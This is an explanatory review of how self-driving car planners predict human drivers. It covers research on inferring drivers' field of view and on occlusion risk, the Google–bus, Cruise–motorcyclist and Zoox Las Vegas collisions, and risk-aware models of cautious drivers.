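### Estimating what a driver can see

The planner cannot directly observe what another driver sees, but it can infer this from the driver's actions. *In View or Out of View* (Fu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that makes this inference and then adjusts the car's actions. The filter works on top of an existing planner, called the base policy, and has three steps.

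The first step estimates the driver's viewing angle, θ. The software starts with several candidate angles and a probability for each. Every time the driver acts, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

> new probability of θ ∝ (probability of this action if the angle is θ) × (old probability of θ)

Suppose a self-driving car in the next lane signals to move over when its centre is 10 m ahead of the human's car and 3.5 m to the side. A driver whose view is a 90° cone can see it, but one with a 30° cone cannot, because at that sideways distance a car enters the narrower cone only when it is 3.5 / tan 15° ≈ 13 m ahead. Suppose also that a driver who sees the signal keeps the same speed with probability 0.1, and one who doesn't with probability 0.9. If the software starts with the two angles equally likely and the human keeps the same speed, it raises the probability of the narrow view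 from 50% to 90%.

In the second step, the software simulates the next few seconds for each action the car might take. For each candidate angle, it calculates the share of that time the car would spend in the driver's view, then averages these shares, weighting each by the probability of its angle.

The third step scores the actions, and the lowest score wins:

> score = −log(probability the base policy gives the action) + λ × (expected share of time in view)

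Engineers set λ. A negative value rewards being seen, a positive value rewards staying out of view, and zero leaves the base policy unchanged. In the same example, both cars start at the same speed and the simulation lasts 3 seconds. If the self-driving car holds its speed, it stays hidden from the driver with the narrow view. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it enters that driver's view after about 1.75 seconds.

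| Action | Base policy's probability | Expected share of time in view | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = −2 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Accelerate | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.92 | −0.03 | 1.87 |

The car accelerates only if the engineers want the driver to see it.

Fu and colleagues limit how far the filter can depart from the base policy. The filter never selects an action that has zero probability under the base policy, and it changes nothing until the evidence favours some viewing angle clearly enough. They also assume that the base policy has already ruled out unsafe actions, so the filter does not check for collisions.

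The inference can be wrong when a driver has another reason for an action. In the example, a driver who saw the signal and wanted to stay in front would also keep the same speed, and the software would conclude that this driver had a narrow view. Fu and colleagues warn that a method may attribute an action to the wrong cause unless it estimates a person's vision and intentions together. Mistaking a competitive driver for an unaware one may do little harm if the merging car waits for both. The mistake matters if the car responds by moving forward to make itself visible, because the competitive driver may then speed up.

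### Fewer collisions when the cars stayed out of view

Fu and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated eight-lane highway with 80 other vehicles. The simulated human driver could see 40 m ahead within a cone 30°, 60° or 90° wide. The driver changed lanes whenever a faster lane seemed free, and so could steer into a vehicle outside the cone. The filter could change only the acceleration of surrounding cars within 45 m. Their base policy still made all the lane-change decisions.

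The experiments used two kinds of traffic. Rule-based cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model with a standard rule for changing lanes, and learned cars used a neural network trained by trial and error. Each combination of traffic, viewing angle and filter setting had 20 sessions of 60 seconds. In a separate study, 12 people drove through the rule-based traffic with the arrow keys while a mask hid everything outside a 30° or 60° cone.

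| Mean collisions per session | No filter | Out of view | In view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated human, rule-based traffic, 60° | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Simulated human, learned traffic, 60° | 3.55 | 2.50 | 3.05 |
| Simulated human, learned traffic, all three angles | 4.03 | 2.62 | – |
| Twelve people, rule-based traffic | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.42 |

Staying out of view gave the fewest collisions in every row. With rule-based traffic at 60°, there were 15 collisions over 20 sessions without the filter, 8 with the filter set to stay out of view and 30 with it set to move into view. But with learned traffic at the same angle, moving into view also led to fewer collisions than using no filter. Neither setting helped in rule-based traffic when the human had a 30° view. Fu and colleagues explain that this driver collided mostly with vehicles it never saw, whatever the filter did.

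The result for real people is much weaker than the averages suggest. Multiplying the average collisions per participant by the 12 participants gives 15 collisions without the filter, 14 in the out-of-view condition and 17 in the in-view condition. The out-of-view condition had only one fewer collision than the unfiltered one, so a single unlucky participant could reverse the order. Participants did rate the out-of-view cars as significantly more helpful than the unfiltered ones (p = 0.036), and 7 of the 12 preferred them.

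### Why being seen did not help

In the highway test, when cars stayed out of the human's view, those ahead tended to accelerate until they had left the visible area. The traffic spread out, and the human braked less. With rule-based traffic at 60°, the human covered 1,907 m in a minute, against 1,686 m without the filter. Cars that moved into view instead gathered in front of the human, who had to steer around them. Lane changes in rule-based traffic rose from 19.9 to 27.8 per session.

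The test therefore changed both what the human could see and how much room the human had. A car that pulls 40 m ahead is safer for the driver behind it even if that driver has perfect sight, so researchers would have to compare visible and hidden cars at the same distance to separate the two effects.

The filter can also keep a car where it is instead of moving it away. In the worked example, the setting that keeps the car out of view makes it hold its position just outside the edge of the driver's cone. A car directly beside the human would score well for the same reason, and on a real road that is the blind spot. Fu and colleagues don't report where the cars were when the collisions happened, so it is unclear how often the filter kept cars in such places.

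Their simulated driver differs from a real one in other ways. It has a single forward cone of vision, with no mirrors or glances over the shoulder, so it cannot see anything beside or behind it. The cone also stays the same width for the whole session, although Fu and colleagues acknowledge that real attention moves around. The simulated driver follows the same kind of decision rules that the filter uses to infer the viewing angle, which makes the inference easier than it would be with a real driver.

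The simulated human crashes far more often than drivers on real roads. In rule-based traffic with a 60° view and no filter, it crashed about once every 2 km, while the commuters in Lee and colleagues' study drove more than 38,000 km without a crash. The simulated human also has no mirrors, so a method that prevents half of its crashes may help a driver with mirrors much less.

The simulation also differs from current traffic because it put one human among many self-driving cars that could rearrange the traffic together. Today, a self-driving car mostly merges among humans and controls only its own position. Unlike the simulated cars, it benefits from being seen, because it needs the driver behind to make room. None of the highway conditions included a car that merged on the assumption that a particular human would see it and brake, so the study does not measure the risk added when that assumption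 is wrong.

The researchers' second test, a cooking game, comes closer to it. A human and a robot had to pass each other ingredients, and the human's view was again limited. One of the robot's base policies, called Bayes, inferred the human's goal while assuming the human could see everything. Steering that robot into view raised the number of dishes delivered per episode by just over half, from 0.69 to 1.06. The two policies without that assumption improved by about a fifth. When people played the game, they completed an average of 11.75 subtasks with the robot that was steered into view and 3.17 with the one that wasn't.

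Visibility helped in the kitchen because people could act on what they saw. In the version people played, they could not look for an ingredient until they had seen the robot carrying it. A visible car on the highway gave the human nothing similar to act on and mostly took up space. Merging combines both situations, because the driver has to know about the car to make room for it, but the car also takes up some of that room. Fu and colleagues' highway results therefore make a better case for keeping out of other drivers' way when the car has no need to merge, and they don't justify merging unseen.

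### When each driver sees a different scene

Other traffic can also block a driver's view. A lorry between two cars can hide each from the other, so each driver plans as if the other car did not exist. *I Know You Can't See Me* (Kahn, Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2021) uses hypergames to study this problem at an intersection.

An ordinary game assumes that all the players know who is playing, what everyone can do and what everyone wants. In a hypergame, the players may hold different pictures of the same situation. Kahn and colleagues use three levels:

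- At level 0, everyone sees everyone, as if vehicles were transparent.
- At level 1, each driver plans using only the vehicles they can see and ignores the hidden areas.
- At level 2, at least one driver, such as a self-driving car, knows that the others have incomplete pictures and works out what each of them is missing.

The researchers calculate the paths that drivers would choose at level 0, then calculate them again with each driver's incomplete picture. They compare the smallest distance between vehicles in the two cases:

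> occlusion risk = smallest distance if everyone sees everyone − smallest distance if drivers ignore what is hidden

If two cars would pass 8 m apart with full vision but only 1 m apart with the blocked view, the added risk is 7 m. A blocked view adds no risk if the drivers would have done the same thing with full vision, for example because one was going to wait for the lorry. This measure is useful for judging a driver model because it separates the danger of the situation from the danger added by the blocked view.

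Kahn and colleagues applied the method to recordings of more than 3,500 vehicles at a busy Canadian intersection. They looked at cars turning left across oncoming traffic and cars turning right without a protected signal. To find more dangerous cases, they added an imaginary vehicle at different places in each recorded scene, at speeds taken from the real traffic, and checked whether it hid one driver from another. They discarded a crash if the cars came into view immediately and an emergency manoeuvre could still prevent it.

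The recordings alone gave 1,534 scenes with a blocked view and 2 simulated crashes. Adding vehicles raised these to 105,914 scenes and 80 crashes. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a 4,000% gain, but it came from testing many more scenes. The crash rate per scene fell from about 1 in 770 to about 1 in 1,300. These rates don't estimate real crash risk, because the researchers chose where to put the extra vehicles and calculated how the drivers would respond.

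Of the 80 crashes, 78 involved a left turn, and in 69 a driver followed another vehicle through the intersection without being able to see what was coming. On average, the two cars became visible to each other 1.65 seconds before impact. Kahn and colleagues compare this with a typical reaction time of 1.3 to 1.5 seconds, which leaves 0.15 to 0.35 seconds to brake or steer. Even hard braking at 8 m/s² would reduce a car's speed by less than 3 m/s in that time. A planner that waits to see whether the other driver reacts would therefore have too little time left to avoid the crash.

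The study includes no lane changes, and cars moving in the same direction usually close on each other much more slowly than cars meeting in an intersection. The method could still apply to a motorway where two cars on either side of a lorry both decide to move into the middle lane in front of it. The lorry may hide the cars from each other until both have started to move, so each driver may see an empty space. If one of the cars is self-driving and can see past the lorry, it could recognise that the other driver cannot. Kahn and colleagues did not test whether a planner with this information would avoid the crashes they found.

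More work has gone into the opposite problem, in which the self-driving car cannot see the other vehicle. Zhang and Fisac (2021), in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, assume that a hidden vehicle sees everything and tries to cause a collision. The car may continue only if it could still avoid that collision once the vehicle came into view. This also protects against a hidden driver who has not noticed the car, since that driver can do no worse than one trying to hit it. The protection does not cover vehicles that the car's sensors can already see. The planner relies on ordinary predictions for those, which will be wrong if they assume that a driver has seen the car when the driver has not.

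## Drivers who did not give way: two lane-change collisions and the fleet record

A driver with a clear view of a self-driving car may still not make room for it. Two low-speed collisions in California illustrate this risk. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own reports, a video from a bus and the claims in a lawsuit. These sources describe what happened but don't include the software's forecasts, so any explanation that blames the driver model rests on inference or on what company officials said afterwards.

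### The Google car and the bus

On 14 February 2016, a Lexus that Google had converted into a self-driving car was heading east on El Camino Real in Mountain View, with a test driver behind the wheel. It signalled a right turn at Castro Street from the far right-hand lane, which was wide enough for turning cars to pass traffic going straight. The car moved to the right side of the lane to pass a queue at the red light. According to Business Insider's *Google's self-driving car hit a bus*, engineers had taught the cars to do this because most human drivers do. Sandbags around a storm drain then blocked the way, and the car stopped.

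Crowe (2016), in *Watch Google's Self-Driving Car Hit a Bus*, reproduces the account that Google gave the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). When the light turned green, traffic in the lane began to pass the stationary car. After a few vehicles, the car started moving back towards the centre of the lane to get around the sandbags. The test driver saw a public bus approaching from behind and believed it would stop or slow down. About three seconds later, the car hit the side of the bus. The car was travelling at less than 2 mph (0.9 m/s) and the bus at about 15 mph (6.7 m/s).

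The car never left its lane, but like a merge in dense traffic, its plan worked only if the driver behind held back. The bus's cameras showed that the gap the car was aiming for, between the bus and the SUV ahead, was little more than a car's length, Pritchard (2016) reported for the Associated Press in *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus*. Neither the test driver nor any of the 16 people on the bus was hurt. The impact crumpled the front left side of the car, tore off a radar unit, and did between $2,000 and $3,000 of damage to the bus.

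### Two predictions that did not match

"We saw the bus, we tracked the bus," Chris Urmson, the head of Google's project, said in *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street* (Pritchard, 2016), adding that they thought it was going to slow down. According to CIO's *Google explains why its self-driving car crashed into that bus*, he later said the software had estimated that the bus had too little space to get through, and so assumed its driver would stop. Urmson said the bus driver thought there was plenty of room.

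The bus driver was also predicting what the car would do. According to a second-hand account in Motor Authority, he expected it to stop. He had good reason to, since the car had been standing still while several vehicles passed. It had also signalled a right turn, and if that signal was still on, it pointed away from the direction the car was about to move.

Rough arithmetic shows how long the software's prediction could have remained plausible. If the front of the bus was 15 m behind the car three seconds before impact and the bus held a steady 15 mph, its front would have been about 5 m past the car at contact, which fits a collision with the side of the bus. The 15 m is a guess, because the published accounts give no distance.

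| Time before impact | Distance from the bus to the car | Braking the bus would need to stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 15 m | 1.5 m/s² |
| 2 s | 8.3 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 1 s | 1.6 m | 14 m/s² |

At the start, the bus driver could have let the car in with gentle braking. A second before the impact, the bus could no longer have stopped in time, so any prediction that it would yield was wrong. The car could still have stopped, because moderate braking of 2 m/s² from 2 mph takes less than half a second and about 20 cm. Frequent replanning should be good at catching this kind of error, and the published accounts don't explain why it didn't. The software may have kept predicting that the bus would slow, or it may have recognised the problem and responded too late.

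The car would have waited if it had predicted correctly. On the same assumptions, a 12 m bus would have cleared the car in about four seconds. The wrong prediction therefore led the car to risk a collision to save a few seconds. The people on the bus shared that risk but gained nothing from the manoeuvre. The risk beforehand depended on how often bus drivers yield in this situation, which can't be determined from one collision.

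The test driver had made the same prediction as the software, so he did not provide an independent check. This also makes it harder to judge whether the software drove badly. In Popular Science's *A motorcyclist is suing GM after crashing into its self-driving car*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith describes two possible tests, one comparing the software with a human driver and the other with the self-driving cars of its day. The test driver's prediction suggests that a human might have pulled out too, although someone who was steering might have kept watching the bus and stopped.

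### What Google accepted and changed

Google said it "clearly" bore "some responsibility", because there would have been no collision if its car had not moved. Urmson said fault was "not black and white" and that he believed the car was already moving when the bus began to pass. The transit agency concluded from the video that its driver was not responsible. An independent claims adjuster had not yet decided who was liable.

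Google then changed its software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than smaller ones. It also added 3,500 tests, according to Motor Authority, but Fortune (2016) reports about 3,500 hours of new tests.

The change was the obvious repair if the software had the right kind of model but overestimated how often bus drivers give way. Urmson's later explanation suggests a different error, that the software used its own calculation of whether there was room to predict what the bus driver would do. Lowering the estimate for buses makes the car more cautious around them without correcting that error. The driver of a small van may also see room where the software calculates that there is none, and a rule about large vehicles helps little with vans.

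### The Cruise car and the motorcyclist

The second collision happened on 7 December 2017 on Oak Street in San Francisco, a one-way street with three lanes. A Chevrolet Bolt operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was driving itself with a test driver at the wheel. It started moving from the centre lane to the left lane, then moved back towards the centre lane and collided with a motorcycle ridden by Oscar Nilsson. He fell and injured his neck and shoulder.

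Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, reconstructs GM's version from the company's report to the California DMV. The car was travelling at 12 mph in heavy traffic. It began to merge into a gap between two vehicles in the left lane, but a minivan ahead slowed suddenly. The gap was closing, so the car returned to the centre lane. Nilsson was doing about 17 mph and riding between the centre and right lanes, a practice called lane splitting that is legal in California. According to GM, he moved into the centre lane while the car was still re-centring itself, glanced off its side, wobbled and fell.

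Nilsson's complaint, as quoted by Lemberg Law, the firm that represented him, instead places him behind the car. It alleges that he rode straight on once the car had cleared the lane, and that the car then "suddenly veered back" and struck him. According to *SF Motorcyclist Sues GM Over AV Crash* (Baron, 2018), the complaint also alleges that the test driver had "commanded" the car to change lanes. If so, a person chose the manoeuvre, and the software controlled how the car carried it out and when the car abandoned it.

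According to GM's filing, the police found Nilsson at fault under section 21755(a) of the California Vehicle Code for passing another vehicle on the right when it was not safe. His lawyer said Nilsson never received a citation. In the police report, which Popular Science obtained, the test driver said he grabbed the wheel to take control but collided with the motorcycle at the same moment.

Nilsson sued GM for negligence in January 2018. They settled a little over four months later on undisclosed terms, and his lawyer would confirm only that the case had "resolved to my client's satisfaction", according to Carrier Management (2018). No court ruled on who was at fault or tested either account against the car's data.

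### Breaking off a lane change

Returning to the original lane can be dangerous, even though the space was free a moment ago, because other people respond to a lane change as soon as it begins. A rider who sees a car move left will expect it to keep going and may move into the space it is leaving. The more clearly the car has signaled its intention, the more confident the rider can be in doing so. If the car then turns back, it may hit the rider.

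Based on the speeds in GM's report, Nilsson was riding about 5 mph (2.2 m/s) faster than the car. At that difference, a motorcycle 2.2 m long takes nearly 3 seconds to pass a car 4.2 m long, and it may be in the space the car needs to return for all of that time. If the car starts to turn back just as the motorcycle reaches its rear bumper, a rider who takes 1.5 seconds to react will be more than three-quarters of the way along the car before braking.

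Breaking off can also be the worse choice even when it is less likely to cause a collision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that continuing into the shrinking gap carries a 10% chance of bumping the minivan at low speed, and turning back carries a 2% chance of hitting a motorcyclist. A planner that treated all collisions as equally harmful would turn back. But if the planner counts bumping the minivan as 1 unit of harm and hitting the motorcyclist as 20, continuing has an expected harm of 0.1 and turning back 0.4.

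The car could also have slowed down while straddling the two lanes. From 12 mph, braking at 3 m/s² stops a car in 1.8 seconds and just under 5 m. This leaves it awkwardly placed and could surprise whoever is behind it, but it doesn't move sideways across someone's path. Whether this would have worked on Oak Street depends on how far over the car already was and how close the minivan was, neither of which appears in the published accounts.

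A correct driver model could have helped at two points. If it had predicted that the minivan would slow, the car would have had no reason to start the lane change. But sudden braking in heavy traffic is hard to predict, so a more realistic goal is for the planner to allow for it and check that the car could still abandon the lane change safely.

The model would also have had to predict what Nilsson would do when the centre lane opened up, and the difficulty of that depends on which account is right. If he was directly behind the car, almost any model should have predicted that he would continue along his lane. The prediction was harder if he was between lanes, because the model had to account for the chance that he might move into the space. A model that assigns every vehicle to one lane would represent a rider in that position incorrectly, though nothing in the published accounts shows that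 Cruise used such a model.

The software may also have predicted Nilsson's path correctly but given it too little weight, or its sensors may not have detected him. These failures would look the same to a witness, but they need different fixes. A better model of human drivers would help only if the prediction was wrong.

### What the cars' own data could show

California required Google to keep the data from the moments before and after a collision. "It's all there," Robert Peterson, an insurance law expert, told the Associated Press after the bus crash. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, demanded that companies publish the data and video from every such crash.

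Casey argues that records like these make it possible to assign fault without finding the faulty line of code. The title of his article adapts *res ipsa loquitur*, a legal rule that lets a court infer negligence from the circumstances of an accident. He points to a fatal 2016 crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot. A lorry driver's account had implied that the Tesla was going faster than 85 mph, but the car's data showed 74 mph.

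This works for deciding fault because a court can compare what the car did with what a careful driver would have done. It is less useful for identifying a prediction error. Positions and speeds from Oak Street might show that the car turned into an occupied space, but not whether the software had predicted that the space would be empty. To find that out, investigators would need the forecasts computed at each step, the other plans the software evaluated and their scores.

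### From two collisions to a crash rate

Two collisions don't show how often self-driving cars make such mistakes, and the early fleet figures don't either. Google reported that its cars drove themselves about 400,000 miles on city streets between September 2014 and November 2015 without causing a collision, and Pritchard estimated that they had covered another 100,000 by the time they hit the bus. One collision in 500,000 miles is a rate of 2 per million. If such collisions happen independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 11 per million miles, so the true rate could have been very low or very high.

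Counting every crash gives a larger sample, but it measures how often the cars crash for any reason. By January 2016, Google's cars had been in 17 crashes over more than 1.3 million miles, or about 13 per million miles, and Crowe reports that human error caused all of them. Comparing that rate with police records of human drivers' crashes would make the self-driving cars look worse than they were, because companies testing them have to report even minor damage, while many human drivers never report a scraped bumper.

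In most of the earlier collisions involving Google's cars, another driver had hit the car from behind. The driver behind is often at fault in a rear-end crash, but the car's model of other drivers may still have contributed. A self-driving car might brake because it wrongly predicts that someone is about to move into its lane, and the driver behind might not stop in time. A table of crash types would put this crash in the same category as one in which an inattentive driver hit the car while it was waiting at a red light.

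Fault findings have a similar limitation, because a company could be blamed for no crashes even if its cars kept surprising the people around them. Companies reported about 40 crashes of self-driving cars in California between January 2017 and the settlement of Nilsson's lawsuit. Cruise cars were in 33 of them, and state records attributed none to Cruise. Those 33 presumably include the Oak Street collision, even though the car's return to its lane helped cause it.

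Much more data exists now. The California DMV had received 915 collision reports by 9 January 2026. Its list shows crashes on four days in the last week of 2025 involving Waymo, which grew out of Google's project. The count rises as a fleet drives more, so it is a poor measure of safety unless it is divided by the miles driven.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report to US federal regulators about a crash involving a Waymo car and a motorcycle in San Francisco in August 2025. The car had stopped in a queue for a red light, and the motorcycle began to pass it on the right within the same lane. The report lists the car's speed as 0 mph and a minor injury without a hospital stay. Waymo supplied the narrative, and the exact date and street names are blacked out.

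In both this crash and the Oak Street collision, a motorcycle passed a self-driving car on the right and the two made contact. But here the car was standing in a queue, so it was not relying on anyone to yield. If a study put both crashes in a category such as "same-direction side contact", the total would combine a crash that may have involved a prediction error with one in which the car's prediction probably made no difference. The same category could also include crashes in which human drivers cut in front of Waymo cars and clipped them.

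### What a comparison by crash type can establish

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers by type of crash. This is more informative than a single overall rate, in which a large improvement at intersections could hide a problem with lane changes. A fair comparison has to use human driving on similar roads in the same cities and count crashes of the same severity. Dividing the crashes by type also means that the comparison needs a lot of miles.

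Suppose human drivers have 0.2 same-direction sideswipe crashes with injuries per million miles (an invented figure). An equally safe fleet would average two such crashes over 10 million miles, but it would have none about 14% of the time by chance. Having no such crashes over that distance would therefore be weak evidence that the fleet was safer than human drivers. Over 50 million miles, an equally safe fleet would average ten and have four or fewer only about 3% of the time.

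A low rate, if it held up, would show that the whole system has fewer crashes of that type per mile, but not that the driver model predicts people well. The planner may leave such large gaps that wrong predictions rarely cause a crash, or the cars may seldom change lanes. If a fleet has half as many lane-change crashes per mile as human drivers but changes lanes only a quarter as often, each of its lane changes is twice as likely as a human driver's to end in a crash.

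If the cars were hit from behind at a high rate, the cause would be just as unclear. They might be braking unexpectedly because of bad forecasts, or stopping for amber lights when the drivers behind expect them to continue. Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by checking what the cars were doing just before each crash, but they would need the cars' forecasts to tell whether a prediction had failed.

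Crash rates also leave out most wrong predictions, because somebody usually brakes in time. If the bus driver in Mountain View had stopped a metre short, the software's judgement would have been just as poor, but the DMV would have received no report. A count of the self-driving cars' own collisions also omits crashes between the vehicles behind them. To measure how often the driver model is wrong, researchers would have to compare its predictions with what people did in ordinary merges, including the many without a collision.

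## A driver who stopped: the Zoox crash in Las Vegas in 2025

Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, operates robotaxis, which are self-driving cars that carry passengers with no driver on board. The company blamed the Las Vegas crash of 8 April 2025 on a wrong prediction by its car. That leaves less to guesswork than in the Mountain View and San Francisco collisions, where outsiders had to infer what the software had predicted.

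### Steering behind a car that then stopped

The robotaxi was empty and heading east in the right-hand lane at 4:24 pm, in clear weather. A passenger car edged out of a driveway ahead. According to the crash report that Platform Aeronaut reproduces, the car's driver seemed to be starting a left turn to go west, so the car must have come from the robotaxi's right. The software predicted that the driver would keep going. The robotaxi slowed and steered right, but the driver stopped abruptly to let it pass. The robotaxi then braked hard but still hit the car's left front corner.

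Steering towards the side the car had come from makes sense only if the car was about to move out of the way. The crash report lists the robotaxi's movement as a lane or road departure and places the other car in the shoulder lane. So the collision probably happened outside the robotaxi's original lane, and the robotaxi might have missed the car if it had stayed in that lane.

Zoox initially reported no injuries. It updated the report in June 2025 after the other driver claimed to have neck, back and wrist pain. The report also lists a speed of 11 mph, but not when the robotaxi was going that fast. If the robotaxi braked from 40 mph to 11 mph before impact, it lost more than nine-tenths of its kinetic energy, which would fit the minor damage.

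### What Zoox told the regulator

Zoox described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), a form on which manufacturers report safety defects. The fault could occur when the robotaxi was travelling faster than 40 mph and another vehicle edged out of a driveway towards its lane, then stopped. The software might make "an inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would enter the lane. The robotaxi might plan its path around that prediction and be unable to respond in time. The recall covered 270 vehicles, including driverless robotaxis and test cars with safety drivers.

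Zoox took all its driverless cars out of service on the day of the crash. By 10 April, it had confirmed through simulation that the fault appeared only above 40 mph. It put cars back into service where maximum speeds were lower, but kept them off the faster Las Vegas routes. It confirmed the cause on 11 April and had updated every affected vehicle by 17 April, before it filed the recall. The filing gives its submission date as 1 May, but NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025), gives 25 April. Zoox announced the recall on 6 May, according to Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall for 270 robotaxis following Las Vegas collision* (2025).

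The filing doesn't explain what the update changed. Zoox may have made the software less certain about what drivers who creep forward will do, or stopped the car from steering based on such predictions. Zoox's later recalls concern other faults, such as unnecessary lane-line crossings (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, 2025) and trouble with smoke (Campbell, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, 2026). That is only weak evidence that the update worked, because a fault can persist without leading to a recall.

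The filing also doesn't explain why 40 mph matters. The forecasts might get worse with speed, or the car might have too little room to correct for a bad one. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 m from 25 mph but needs about 23 m from 40 mph.

Zoox's accounts differ on how fast the other car was moving. *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025) reprints a public statement in which the company described the car as "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane. In its filing with NHTSA, the company described vehicles that "creep forward, but stop eventually". The filing covers a type of situation rather than this one crash, so the two descriptions could both be accurate if the driver crept out, sped up and then stopped. The filing deserves more weight as an account of the defect, but neither document gives the car's speed.

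That speed affects how bad the prediction was. At a braking rate of 3 m/s², a car moving at 5 m/s needs about 4 m to stop. If it is closer than that to the robotaxi's lane, it will probably enter the lane, so a confident forecast may be reasonable. A car creeping at 1 m/s can stop in less than 20 cm, so its driver can still change their mind at the edge of the lane.

### How avoiding one collision can cause another

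An invented example shows how the driver's safer choice can lead to a crash. A robotaxi is traveling at 18 m/s, just over 40 mph, and is 40 m from a car whose front bumper has reached the edge of the robotaxi's lane. The car is 5 m long, and the rest of it still blocks the shoulder lane. The car's driver either continues across at 3 m/s or stops immediately.

| What the robotaxi does | The driver continues | The driver stops |
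|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane and speed | Hits the car | Passes in front of it |
| Keeps its speed and moves into the shoulder lane | Passes behind the car | Hits it |
| Brakes at 7 m/s² in its own lane | Stops about 17 m short | Stops about 17 m short |

At a steady speed, the robotaxi reaches the car's position after 2.2 seconds. If the driver continues, the car has moved almost 7 m by then, so it has cleared the shoulder lane but still blocks the robotaxi's lane. If the driver stops, the car stays in the shoulder lane and the robotaxi's lane remains clear. The planner is steering out of the lane that is safe if the driver yields, so yielding has become dangerous, and the driver has no way of knowing this.

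Hard braking works here whether the driver stops or keeps going, but it risks a rear-end crash if someone is following closely. Suppose a planner is set to count a collision as 1 unit of harm and the risk from hard braking as 0.01. Steering behind the car causes a collision only if the driver stops, so it is the better choice only if the chance of that is below 1%.

Suppose that 1 driver in 10 stops in this situation. A forecast that the driver will continue would be right nine times out of ten and do reasonably well on an accuracy test, but the planner should still brake. If the software puts the chance of stopping at 1 in 1,000, the planner steers instead of braking, and the robotaxi hits a car in one of every ten such encounters. Zoox's phrase "inaccurately confident" fits this error, in which the software may predict the most likely outcome correctly but underestimate the chance of the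 alternative. Some planners lower their confidence in a forecast when the driver begins to depart from it, but this helps only if the self-driving car still has room to change course.

### Drivers who turn down a good bet

Stopping for a vehicle approaching at 40 mph is ordinary behaviour, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the driver in Las Vegas was unusually timid. But some drivers also stop when going would be the better choice on average, and a theory-of-mind model that assumes people maximise their expected reward will underestimate how often this happens.

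Suppose a driver gains 5 points by going ahead, loses 300 in a crash, and gets 0 for stopping. If the chance of a crash is 0.01, the expected value of going is

> 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 300 = +1.95

A driver who maximises expected value goes. If the same driver feels that the chance of a crash is 0.04, the calculation becomes

> 0.96 × 5 − 0.04 × 300 = −7.2

and the driver stops. The road is no more dangerous than before. The break-even probability is 5/305, or about 1.6%, so a small misjudgement of a rare event is enough to reverse the decision.

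Researchers often allow for mistakes by assuming that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the action with the highest expected reward but sometimes choose a worse one. For this driver, the model gives

> probability of going = exp(1.95θ) / (exp(1.95θ) + 1)

The parameter θ controls how reliably the driver picks the better option. At θ = 1, the driver goes 88% of the time. At θ = 0, the choice is random and the driver goes half the time. Since θ can't be negative, no setting predicts that most drivers will stop. The model is therefore misspecified for a group of cautious drivers, and even with more data, its forecast that they will go won't fall below 50%.

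Cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics, can represent these drivers. It replaces the true probabilities with felt ones, using a formula such as

> felt weight = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

When δ is less than 1, rare events count for more than they should. With δ = 0.69, a 1% chance of a crash gets a weight of about 0.04, which is enough to make the driver in the example stop. The theory also multiplies losses by a factor λ. If λ is 2 and the driver judges the probability correctly, going is worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 600 = −1.05, so the driver also stops.

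Both explanations lead to the same prediction here, so a self-driving car that sees this driver stop once cannot tell which one is right. Their predictions can differ in other situations, because a driver who overestimates rare dangers may judge a likely one fairly accurately, while a driver who counts every loss double will be cautious about rare and likely dangers alike. The panicking driver in the Berkeley simulation followed a hand-written rule to stop, which would not help a planner tell the two explanations apart.

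### A yellow light and a questionnaire

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) compared these two kinds of model in a scene where a self-driving car needs to turn left across the path of an oncoming human driver, whose light is yellow. The car can turn if the human is going to stop, but turning could cause a crash if the human tries to beat the light.

Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for paid tasks, what they would do as the human driver. In the scenario, they were returning a rental car. They would get a $500 ticket for running a red light, but stopping would make them late and bring a separate fine. The chance that the light would turn red was either 5% or 95%. The researchers also varied how much the participants knew about that chance and whether they had 8 seconds or unlimited time to answer.

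Most people chose to stop in every condition, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating had the higher expected reward. They weren't choosing carelessly, since they picked the better option in 93% of trials where it was much better. Kwon and colleagues conclude that attitudes to risk matter most when the expected rewards are close.

The risk-aware model predicted the participants' choices better than the noisily rational model. It averaged −5.7 on a logarithmic measure of the distance between predicted and actual choices, where lower is better, while the noisily rational model averaged −3.3. The whole advantage came from the 5% condition. At 95%, where most people made the better choice, the two models did not differ significantly (p = 0.67).

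The design of the comparison somewhat favours the risk-aware model, because that model has more adjustable parameters and the researchers seem to have scored both models on the same answers they used to fit them. They acknowledge that the extra parameters could cause overfitting when data are scarce. The participants also answered a questionnaire about fines rather than facing an approaching car, so the study shows that people can be cautious in their answers, but not how many would brake at a real junction.

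In this scene, failing to expect caution would mostly cause a delay, because a car that wrongly predicts that the human will go waits before turning left. In Las Vegas, the same kind of error led to a collision because the robotaxi's path was clear only if the other driver kept moving. Whether an unexpectedly cautious driver is dangerous depends on what the car's plan requires that driver to do.

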